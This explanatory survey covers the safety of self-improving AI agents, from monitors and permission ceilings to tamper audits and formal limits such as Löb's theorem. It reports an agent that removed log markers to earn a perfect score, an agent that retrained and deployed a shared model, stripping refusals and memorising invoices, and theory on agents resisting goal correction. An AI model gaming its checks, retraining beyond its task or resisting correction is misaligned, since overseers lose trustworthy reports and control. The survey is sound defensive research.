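HyperAgents gave themselves a performance tracker and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. To test whether such improvements carried over to a new task, the researchers took agents that had developed on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and had them build new agents to grade mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the best new agents had a median score of 0.63, compared with 0 when the original agent did the building. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 0.62, while transferring only the task-solving code gave 0.10. The original agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the comparison somewhat overstates the transferred agents' advantage.

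The researchers also let agents keep editing the improvement procedure for 200 rounds. Agents that started with a transferred procedure reached 0.64, compared with 0.61 for those that started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. An inherited procedure therefore gave agents a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it improved their final scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly concludes that studies in the field show improvements in how systems produce later updates, but only in limited settings.

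Approving an edit to the improvement procedure has a much wider effect than approving one new feature, because the procedure shapes edits that nobody has seen yet.

### A repair that replaced the shared model

An agent can also change its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment designed to have a language model edit its own weights. The researchers also tested the model on a damaged copy of itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an agent that changed its model's weights during routine maintenance.

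Irregular, a security company, used an open-weights model, which an organisation can download and run itself. One copy powered a coding agent, and another, loaded from the same saved weights, powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented, and initially got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly.

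The request did not mention training or replacing a model, but the agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version. Both the application and later sessions of the agent then used that version.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Retraining was a reasonable idea because the model could not have known an invented language, and further training is a standard way to teach a model something new. The experiment shows that an ordinary request can lead to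 retraining, but it is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a workplace, where an agent may not have everything it needs to replace the model.

Irregular demonstrated two lasting side effects of retraining a shared model. The model could memorize sensitive information during training and reproduce it later without access to the original source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model.

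Suppose the office assistant shares a model with a chatbot that answers suppliers' questions. The assistant is allowed to read invoices, train the model and deploy new versions. It trains the model on the invoices to correct the chatbot's answers about payment terms. A supplier then learns a competitor's prices from the chatbot, even though nobody gave the chatbot access to the invoices. A monitor on outgoing mail would not detect the leak, because the data moved through the model's weights rather than by email.

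Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering actions, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. This is a clear case of combination, and it is also a rule change if an organisation relies on the model's refusals as one of its controls.

Irregular recommends that controls cover whether the agent's task includes changing the model, and how the organisation evaluates and approves the result. Evaluation is harder, because testing the model on kelp queries would not reveal a leaked price or a missing refusal. Withholding permission to deploy seems a good compromise, since the agent could still train a candidate for someone else to examine. An organisation that keeps the old weights can undo an update, but restoring them also undoes the repair.

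### Edits that improve the score and not the agent

A system that selects agents by score may keep an edit that raises the score without improving the agent. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. The agent's code marked each real tool call in the log, and a checking program treated any such marker in the model's own text as a sign of a fake call.

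One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. It removed the markers that the checker relied on, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker detected nothing. The agent could not see or edit the checker, but it could edit the code that produced the checker's input. The office assistant gained control of its tool approvals in the same way, by editing a catalogue that the harness read.

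*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) calls edits like this harness tampering. Its simplest example is a two-line edit, hidden among harmless ones, that replaces the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the system saves it.

They classify each case on two axes. The first is the role of the affected code in the improvement loop. Execution runs a version of the agent, evaluation turns its outputs into scores, and selection decides which versions to keep. Recording stores versions, results and decisions, and propagation supplies material to later rounds. The second axis is the obligation that the edit breaks:

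| Obligation | What must be true |
|---|---|
| **Measurement validity** | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| **Representational fidelity** | A record matches the event or value it represents |
| **Procedural integrity** | The edit follows the procedure that governs the computation or decision |
| **Authorization and access** | Actions and resources stay within the permitted boundary |
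| **Protected artifacts and state** | Protected objects keep their required contents |
| **Provenance** | Each item has the correct source, run and version |
| **Completeness** | Every required item is present |

Replacing the accuracy with 1.0 breaks representational fidelity in recording. Removing the tool markers would probably also come under recording, perhaps as a failure of completeness. The classification depends only on how the code changed, not on what the model intended or whether the edit helped the agent, so an honest mistake can count as tampering.

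Real edits lack reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues built a test set by planting edits in recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the edits in pairs. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. The pairing made it harder for an auditor to succeed just by recognising Sol's style.

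The set contains 1,765 samples in which the auditor judges whether particular lines are tampering and 1,801 in which it must find the tampered lines itself. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate on the first task, at 90.4%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. It correctly identified the broken obligation for only about half of the tampered edits.

Finding the lines was harder:

| Auditor | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits wrongly flagged |
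|---|---|---|
| **GPT 5.6 Sol** | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| **GPT 5.6 Luna** | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| **Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task** | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering by flagging nearly everything. Wang and colleagues chose Luna, which cost about 3% as much as Sol on this task, to audit published records from real systems.

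### What the audit of real systems found

Besides the three systems used for the test set, the audit covered ADAS, which searches for new agent designs, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne's agents edit their workspaces, but the system does not rewrite its own harness. The last column below gives the average number of findings that the final best agent inherited from its ancestors.

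| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Carried by best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ADAS** | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| **HyperAgents** | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| **ScientistOne** | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| **AFlow** | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

A finding means that Luna reported a problem, and some of those reports will be wrong. If Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each harmless edit, it would produce at least one false finding in 28% of iterations with five harmless edits and 73% of those with twenty. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless edits in the test set were meant to resemble tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases, which would lower the shares.

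Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's results by hand, but the shares are still one model's judgments. They justify looking closely at these systems but aren't reliable enough to show that exactly 84.6% of ADAS iterations contained tampering. Some of the difference between systems may also come from how much code each changes per iteration.

To measure persistence, Wang and colleagues identified the best agent at each point by the system's own selection rule, traced its ancestry and counted the findings still active in its code. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the final agents in runs of 80 to 100 iterations still carried some findings from the first ten, because they had inherited the suspect code and no later edit had removed it. This does not mean that every generation tampered again, or that the agent was selected because of the tampering. Longer ancestries also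 have more opportunities to collect findings, including false ones, which may partly explain why AFlow and ScientistOne, with much shorter runs, carried so few.

The findings are also compatible with real improvements in the systems, because an agent can get better at its work and still contain code that misreports some of it. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a separate coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An edit that only falsified SWE-bench results would not have raised the Polyglot score.

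### Keeping the test out of reach

Wang and colleagues call for evaluation channels that agents cannot tamper with, and existing systems provide some of this protection. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions in the tool-marker experiment and report that agents gamed the score more often when the functions were visible. This supports hiding the functions, but doing so does not always prevent gaming, since the agent with the perfect score gamed a hidden function.

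HyperAgents withheld its final test tasks from the agents. This prevents the agents from learning the answers, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop them from gaming the training score. An agent that games that score can still have many descendants, even if the final test later exposes it.

The protection works only if it covers whatever the checker reads. In the tool-marker case, if a program outside the agent had kept the log of tool calls, the agent could have removed the markers from its own code without affecting the evidence. Protecting the evidence does not fix a weak benchmark, which an agent can exploit without altering any files.

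### Reviewed edits around a protected core

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and core code, with its changes subject to review. A separate program starts and supervises the agent. The agent has a constitution, a document of principles that includes the operator's right to shut the agent down, and it may not delete the constitution's core. The owner chooses how much the agent may change. One mode blocks all edits to the agent's code, another allows ordinary edits but protects the governance files, and a third allows edits to protected files after review.

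Before accepting a change, the harness runs automatic checks and takes a fingerprint of the exact text. A panel of language models reviews the change, and the harness then checks the fingerprint again to make sure the text didn't change during the review. A second review, which the owner can turn off, covers the whole code base, so it may catch composition failures that the first review misses.

Some controls do not depend on the reviewers. The agent's ordinary tools cannot raise its spending limit, and the supervising program handles the operator's stop command before the agent receives it. Ouroboros also treats a change of model provider as a configuration change that needs an audit. Switching models can remove refusals, as retraining can, without changing the agent's code.

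The main evidence comes from an agent called Hope, which ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 and dealt with about 3,600 people. It made 1,085 self-modifications, and the researchers counted 1,522 reviewed attempts. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts, so the review was more than a formality. But the block rate does not show how many blocked edits were dangerous or how many dangerous edits passed.

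Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which the agent resisted shutdown. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they followed a single line of development and had no comparison agent without the controls. They also acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots. Ouroboros scored highly on several benchmarks, including 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after the researchers removed one improper success. Those tests used frozen versions of the agent, so they show that the harness is capable, but not that its controls keep working while it changes.

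### Contracts that survive retraining

Reviewing code cannot establish what a retrained model will do. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, avoid this problem by checking the model's outputs with code that works the same way whatever the weights are. The user states which inputs are valid and what must be true of the output. If Φ(x) means that input x is valid, and Ψ(x, y) means that y is an acceptable output for x, the agent f must satisfy:

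For every x, if Φ(x), then Ψ(x, f(x)).

A language model writes the agent's program and attaches a contract of this kind to each call the program makes to a model. A wrapper checks the model's answers and returns one that meets the contract. If none does, it returns a fallback that a verifier has already proved acceptable. The verifier also proves that the whole program meets the user's requirements as long as each call meets its contract. Training can then change the weights freely, because a worse model only makes the wrapper use the fallback more often.

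For the office assistant, a contract might require every reminder to go to an approved address and use a standard form with only the supplier's name and the due date filled in. The fallback could be the same form without the name. If retraining made the model propose attaching an invoice, the wrapper would reject the proposal.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that any agent their method, SEVerA, produces meets its specification for every valid input and any setting of the weights. Their experiments found no violations, as the theorem predicts, and, more informatively, showed that the contracts did not make the agents less useful. On a benchmark where agents annotate programs so that a verifier can prove them correct, SEVerA succeeded on 97.0% of tasks, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. On customer-service tasks for an airline, it passed 52.6% with a small Qwen model, more than a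 constrained agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The guarantee is only as good as the specification and the user's checking code, which are assumed to be correct. Checking that an address is on a list is easy, but checking that a free-form reply reveals nothing from the invoices is much harder. A contract of this form also checks each input-output pair separately, so it cannot express the calendar assistant's purpose rule, which compares what the agent would disclose in different circumstances. The proof applies only to the program that the verifier examined. If the agent can later rewrite that program, something outside the agent must block the new version until it also passes verification.

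## A ceiling that no self-change can raise

A guarantee that covers every later version of an agent needs a property that no allowed change can break, however many changes the agent makes. Computer scientists call this an inductive invariant. The agent might try to maintain one by judging its own changes, or an outside monitor might enforce one. Outside enforcement is much easier to prove sound, but it covers less.

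### Properties that survive any number of changes

A property of a system is an inductive invariant if it meets two conditions:

1. It is true at the start.
2. If it is true before an allowed step, it is still true after that step.

The property then holds after the first step, so it holds after the second, and so on for every later step. The proof requires checking each kind of step once, but not predicting which steps the agent will take or how many.

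A limit on the size of each step does not give this assurance. If every step changes some quantity by at most δ, n steps can change it by nδ, which eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The office assistant, adding one tool a week, gained 52 tools in a year and would gain 520 in ten. If the harness instead blocks new tools once the assistant has ten, "at most ten tools" is an inductive invariant.

Trying to prove the second condition can expose a gap in the rules. Suppose the manager wants the assistant to hold only tools the manager has approved. The harness adds tools only from the catalogue, so the proof also requires that the catalogue list only approved tools and that every allowed step keep it that way. But the assistant is allowed to edit shared spreadsheets, and the catalogue is one of them. The proof fails at the spreadsheet edit, which is the step that let the assistant approve its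 own tools.

### Accepting only proven improvements

An obvious invariant for a self-improving agent is that the current version is at least as good as the original. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that would maintain this by proof. One part of the program interacts with the world while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. If it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace the proof searcher too.

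If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. But the machine must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, whether because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time or memory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that proofs about the environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

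Some of this conservatism is unavoidable. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider any program, or gate, that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Suppose an agent should output 1 but currently outputs 0. A candidate replacement could run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts this candidate, it has accepted a program that still outputs 0, and if it rejects the candidate, it has rejected one that correctly outputs 1. So no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. A gate that requires a proof of improvement in a sound system never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

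A gate can avoid this problem by testing candidates under a fixed time limit, because the resulting score is always computable. However, Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while real ability falls. Suppose an agent can solve all 20 tasks in a test, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes one solution fast enough to count and loses the ability to solve another task. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10, but the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. The rule that the score never falls holds at every step, but it doesn't protect the agent's ability. Occasional retests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

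Other researchers replace proofs with statistics. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that accepts a change only if the evidence for it satisfies a risk budget for the whole run. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces a gate called TRUST, which compares each candidate with the current agent on sampled tasks. TRUST also has a budget for the run and corrects for repeated use of the same tasks. Under assumptions about how much that reuse distorts the results, the expected share of accepted changes that lower performance by at least ε stays below a chosen limit.

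Across three benchmarks and two models, a simple gate accepted any change that raised the test score, and an average of 45.59% of the changes it accepted made the agent worse. With TRUST, the average was 2.78%, and agents also finished with higher scores than under earlier statistical gates. This is strong evidence for better gates. But TRUST limits false acceptances, and a loss smaller than ε doesn't count as one. With ε at one percentage point, 30 accepted changes could lower the score by nearly 30 points without a single false acceptance. Gao and colleagues derive a separate lower bound on the total gain for this or a similar reason, since limiting the share of bad changes does not limit the total loss. Both guarantees concern task performance, and an agent can get better at its tasks through changes that also have effects nobody authorised.

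### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent that acts only on proofs faces a further difficulty in building a successor that does the same. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent can approve successors like itself, which can approve further successors, as a tile repeats across a floor.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a child that follows the same rule and uses the same system. By reading the child's code, the parent can prove this:

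*If the child takes an action, T contains a proof that the action is safe.*

What the parent needs is stronger:

*If the child takes an action, the action is safe.*

To get from one to the other, the parent must prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe. It can't avoid this by checking each of the child's actions in advance, because a more capable child is built to find actions the parent has not thought of.

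Write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". The missing step is □φ → φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this step only for statements φ that it can already prove directly. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic contains such sentences. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then:

1. T proves □L → □φ. A proof of L would also give a proof of □L → φ, because the two are equivalent. T can check proofs, so it would prove □L as well, and the two results together give φ.
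2. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can check that proof too, so T proves □L.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves φ.

If T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. An outsider who trusts T can see that the child is as reliable as the parent, but the parent can't prove this within T.

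A parent can prove that a child's system is reliable if that system is weaker than its own. But each generation must then use a weaker system than the last, so if a parent starts five levels above T, its descendants reach T after five generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this decline, but these methods have odd side effects. In one, the agents believe that the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent.

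Later work offers several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) introduces assertibility, a weaker notion than truth, and suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves, and proposes two that remain consistent.

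In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They study agents that choose the action they would have committed to before learning which situation they are in. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, an agent that selects its whole plan at once never strictly prefers a plan that includes changing itself. But such an agent has already made all its decisions, so it never has to rely on a later version of itself whose choices it can't foresee. For agents that choose one action at a time, the theorem also assumes that their separate decisions never conflict, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as sketches that are still far from offering practical advice.

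### When an agent would choose to change its goals

An agent that can change its own goals might also choose to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

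| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | Its future goals | Either policy | Seeks goals that are always satisfied |
| **Ignorant** | Its current goals | Its current policy | Indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| **Realistic** | Its current goals | Its modified policy | Avoids changes that harm its current goals |

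The hedonistic agent uses the bug, since every future then looks perfect to it. The realistic agent expects that its modified self would stop trying to win, and it judges that to be a loss by its current goals.

Everitt and colleagues prove by induction that a realistic agent which starts out choosing perfectly by its original goals will continue to do so. If its present choice is optimal, it rejects any policy that would act worse later, because adopting that policy has a lower value than taking the same outward action and keeping the present policy. Its next choice is therefore optimal too. The earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changed itself only for a strict gain, while this proof also covers ties. The proof applies only to situations the agent reaches, and the agent's policy could be bad in others.

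A realistic agent that preserves its goals will also preserve any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. It may also rewrite itself to stop learning or exploring if either lowers its expected score. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to send a reward for every move.

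The proof also requires perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allow each decision to fall short of the best one by up to ε. The agent values rewards one step later at a fraction γ of their present value, and the most it can obtain is 1/(1 − γ). After t steps, the worst-case loss, up to a constant factor, is:

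min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the agent can obtain at most 10. The loss given by the formula starts at 0.01 and reaches 10, the whole value, at step 67. It can grow this much because discounting makes serious damage 66 steps away look almost negligible today, so an agent with a small margin of error may accept a change that causes it. Near-optimality is therefore not an inductive invariant, even though optimality is.

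If an agent chooses perfectly but its goals are slightly wrong, the corresponding bound for the same numbers is 0.2, and it doesn't increase with time. Tětek and colleagues also stress that these are worst cases and that many imperfect agents would do better. But any real agent makes imperfect choices, and the proof gives no assurance about such agents.

### A ceiling outside the agent

Zhang and Zhang avoid these difficulties by placing the guarantee outside the agent. The agent can have any goals and reason as badly as it likes. When a user grants permission, the grant fixes three things:

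- **Effect ceiling, B:** the set of protected effects that the agent may ever cause under the grant.
- **Initial active authority, P₀:** the part of B that the agent may use at first.
- **Transition envelope:** the kinds of change to the agent or its task under which the grant stays valid.

An effect consists of a type and a resource, such as updating a file in a particular folder. The software running the agent can propose a new active authority at any time. It may always give authority up, but any other change requires evidence. In both cases, the monitor applies a clamp:

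Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

The agent gets only the part of the proposed authority that lies within the ceiling, B, much as an AWS permissions boundary limits a role. Only a new grant from the user can replace B. The envelope is a separate check that can suspend the grant even if every effect stays below the ceiling.

Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor understands action a to request, and let Eff(S, a) be the effects that a really has when the system is in state S. The non-amplification theorem has four premises:

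1. Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted.
2. An action's real effects never exceed its request: Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).
3. All active authority, including authority passed to a delegate, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

It follows that every protected effect in the run lies within a ceiling that the user issued.

The proof is an induction over the run. At the start there are no effects, so the claim is true. Suppose it is true so far and the monitor admits another action. The monitor admits a only if Req(a) ⊆ P, where P is the current active authority. So:

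Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The new effects lie within B, and the claim is still true. If a delegate takes the action, its authority lies within its parent's, and so on up the chain to a user's grant. Changing the agent's code, model or memory doesn't enlarge B, no matter how many changes are made. The design avoids Löb's theorem because the monitor only compares sets and never has to prove that a successor reasons correctly.

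### A test tool that gains a network connection

Suppose a user lets a coding agent read a repository, edit its source files and run tests locally. These three effects are the ceiling. Later, the agent replaces its test tool with one that also reports results to a remote server.

If the envelope doesn't include tool changes, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. If it includes them, the agent may keep working, and its software proposes adding network access because the new tool needs it. Network access isn't in B, so the clamp removes it. The next request to run tests includes sending data, so the monitor denies it and no data leaves the machine. The agent must go back to a local tool or wait for a new grant.

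The result is different if the harness loads the new tool without informing the monitor:

| | What the monitor believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Test tool** | Local | Reports to a remote server |
| **Effects of running it** | Runs tests | Runs tests and sends results |
| **Within the ceiling** | Yes | No |

The monitor follows its rule correctly but uses outdated information, so it admits the action. The same thing happens every time the agent runs the tests, so the number of unauthorised transmissions has no limit. This breaks the second premise. Zhang and Zhang use the case to show that the theorem fails without accurate information about what actions can do. Informing the monitor of every change would help, but a sandbox that blocks the network is probably more dependable here, because the tool then can't send anything even if the monitor's information is wrong.

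### Six kinds of change to watch

Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change, which they call mutations, that may make an old grant unsuitable:

| Class | Example | Why the grant may no longer fit | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control state** | New model, instruction or skill | Something different now chooses the actions | Reassess the agent and continue only if the envelope allows it |
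| **Capability** | New tool, credential or network access | The agent may be able to cause different effects | Recalculate its active authority |
| **Delegation** | New subagent | The user never evaluated the delegate | Limit the delegate to its part of the task |
| **Task or phase** | Moving from drafting to sending | Mistakes may now be irreversible | Give each phase its own authority |
| **Trust context** | Text from a web page becomes a memory | An outsider's words may now steer the agent | Track provenance and review before serious effects |
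| **Enforcement** | Weaker sandbox or approval policy | The original safeguards may be gone | Stop until someone outside the agent approves the change |

The classes overlap: when the agent saves an email as a standing rule, both its control state and its trust context change. The list is therefore a checklist, and the grant determines the response to each change. Enforcement changes need the strictest treatment because they can undermine the theorem's premises even when the agent, its tools and its task stay the same.

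### Evidence that the agent can produce itself

Many organisations let an agent do more after it has performed well. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling but argue that no performance should ever raise the ceiling. The agent often produces its own test results and work history, so it may be able to fake the evidence for its promotion. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent did something similar when it earned a perfect score by removing markers from its log.

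The closure of an agent's initial authority shows how far the agent could promote itself. One calculates it by repeatedly adding any authority for which the agent could produce the evidence using what it already has. Suppose a coding agent's ceiling covers five effects: editing, testing, pushing changes to a shared branch, deploying to a trial server and deploying to customers. At first only editing and testing are active. Passing tests unlocks pushing, ten trouble-free pushes unlock the trial server, and a release manager's signature unlocks deployment to customers.

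The agent can reach the first four effects by itself, so a cautious user should treat all four as available from the first day. The signature requirement keeps the fifth out of reach, provided the agent can't forge or otherwise obtain the signature. If ten trouble-free trial deployments unlocked the fifth effect instead, the worst case would include every effect under the ceiling from the start, even while the agent could only edit and test.

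Evidence from the agent is still useful for preventing accidents, since an agent that often fails its tests probably shouldn't deploy anything. If the evidence is false, the ceiling limits the damage. Statistical gates like TRUST could serve the same purpose. Zhang and Zhang also recommend removing authority the agent has not used for a while, because authority otherwise tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. This reduces the ordinary risk but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the authority back the same way.

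### Order, totals and information flow

The theorem limits which effects can occur, but it applies to each effect separately, regardless of order. If the office assistant's ceiling includes reading invoices and sending email, the assistant can email the invoices to someone outside without exceeding it. Several grants can make this worse, because the guarantee then covers the union of their ceilings. The assistant could read under one grant and send under another, even if neither grant allows both. Zhang and Zhang require a single grant to justify each action in full, which prevents an action from combining authority from two grants but doesn't prevent this sequence. A ceiling also can't detect when a calendar assistant reveals a secret through its choice of slot. Zhang and Zhang leave information flow to other methods, such as labels on data.

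The basic theorem doesn't limit the total number of effects, since the ten-thousandth reminder is the same kind of effect as the first. Zhang and Zhang's fuller model gives each grant a budget of actions, but duplicating a grant can multiply the total budget.

The guarantee also gives less protection the more the ceiling allows. If B contains every possible effect, the theorem still holds but gives no protection. If B is too small, the agent keeps stopping to ask for a new grant, which brings back approval fatigue. Zhang and Zhang have no general method for choosing B. For the office assistant, a ceiling that allows only a fixed reminder form sent to known suppliers would protect far more than one that allows email in general.

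Each premise can fail in practice. An agent may find a way to act that bypasses the monitor. A remote tool may change its behavior without a new version number, and a system may issue a credential that allows more than the underlying permission does. Some coding agents have been able to edit their own settings.

Permitted changes can also combine to produce effects that none of them would have alone. For example, an envelope might allow the agent to add a software package and edit a configuration file, and the two changes together might open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main open problem in their model. They propose estimating, before each action, every effect that any sequence of permitted actions could produce, and proceeding only if all of those effects are within the ceiling. These effects can't be determined exactly when the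 agent can run arbitrary programs, so the estimate must include too many rather than too few, which will sometimes block harmless work. They have not yet tested the design on working agents, so it isn't known how often that would happen.

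## Limits on totals across steps, agents and copies

Restricting the kinds of effects an agent may cause doesn't limit how often it causes them. Keeping a running count can, as it did for the calendar agent that had to keep its total sharing within what the user agreed to. Counting gets harder when some steps do more harm than others, when many agents share one limit, or when an agent makes copies of itself. The best understood case is in privacy research, where mathematicians have proved how small losses of privacy add up.

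### What a hundred small disclosures cost

Suppose the office manager lets an outside analyst ask the assistant questions about the invoices, such as what the average supplier charges. The assistant adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any one supplier. Differential privacy is a way to measure how much an answer can reveal. Take two databases, x and x′, that differ only in one supplier's records. A method M of answering is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers:

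P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one supplier's records can make an answer at most about 1.105 times as likely. A small positive δ allows rare exceptions to this bound.

The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss from k questions is to add up the losses from each one. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) states that if each answer is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the k answers together are (kε, kδ)-differentially private. A hundred questions with ε = 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 10. This guarantees very little privacy, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

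The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total. As set out in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), the answers are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where:

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ′ is an extra failure allowance that the designer chooses. With a hundred questions at 0.1 each and an allowance of 0.00001, the first term is about 4.80 and the second about 1.05, for a total of 5.85. The corresponding factor is about 350 instead of 22,000.

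The total is lower because the losses partly cancel. One noisy answer may make a supplier's prices look high and the next may make them look low, so a hundred answers are very unlikely to all point the same way. The allowance covers the rare runs in which most of them do. Without it, the total can't be lowered in general, because some methods reach the full sum. At these settings, simple addition gives the lower figure for up to 28 questions. The reduction is largest when each loss is tiny. For 10,000 questions with a loss of 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of 100, while the advanced theorem gives only about 5.8.

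Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved the advanced theorem, and Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath later found the best possible bound, according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). Designers can sometimes prove a still lower total if they know more about each method than its ε and δ. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) summarises work that does this.

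These theorems require the designer to fix the privacy loss allowed for every question before the first answer, but an agent usually decides each step as it goes. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues studied two tools for this situation in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022). A privacy filter keeps the total loss within a fixed limit, and a privacy odometer gives a running bound on the loss so far. Their filters give almost the same bound as the advanced theorem, even when someone chooses the loss allowed for each question along the way.

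This works because ε bounds the privacy loss from an answer no matter what the analyst already knows. Nobody has a comparable number for installing a tool or sending an email, so an agent's designer must decide what to count and where to start counting.

### Measuring change from the last step or from the start

Research on side effects shows how much the starting point matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn from rewards and lose points for disturbing their surroundings. At each step the agent receives:

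r − β × d

Here r is the task reward, d is the distance between the world's current state and a baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty on that distance.

Suppose the office assistant earns one point for each tool it adds, and β is 0.3 points per tool. If the baseline is what the assistant would have had by doing nothing that week, each new tool is penalized 0.3 points once. Every addition then gains a net 0.7 points, so the assistant adds one every week and has 52 new tools after a year. If the baseline is the starting state, each new tool is penalized 0.3 points in every week that it remains. A tool added in the first week earns one point but brings 15.6 points in penalties over the year. Only tools added in the last three weeks earn more than their penalties, so the assistant ends the year with three new tools. This penalty is still not a hard limit, because a large enough reward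 would outweigh it.

The starting state is a poor baseline when other people or processes change the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested three distance measures in a simulation where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. With two of the measures, an agent that used the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly.

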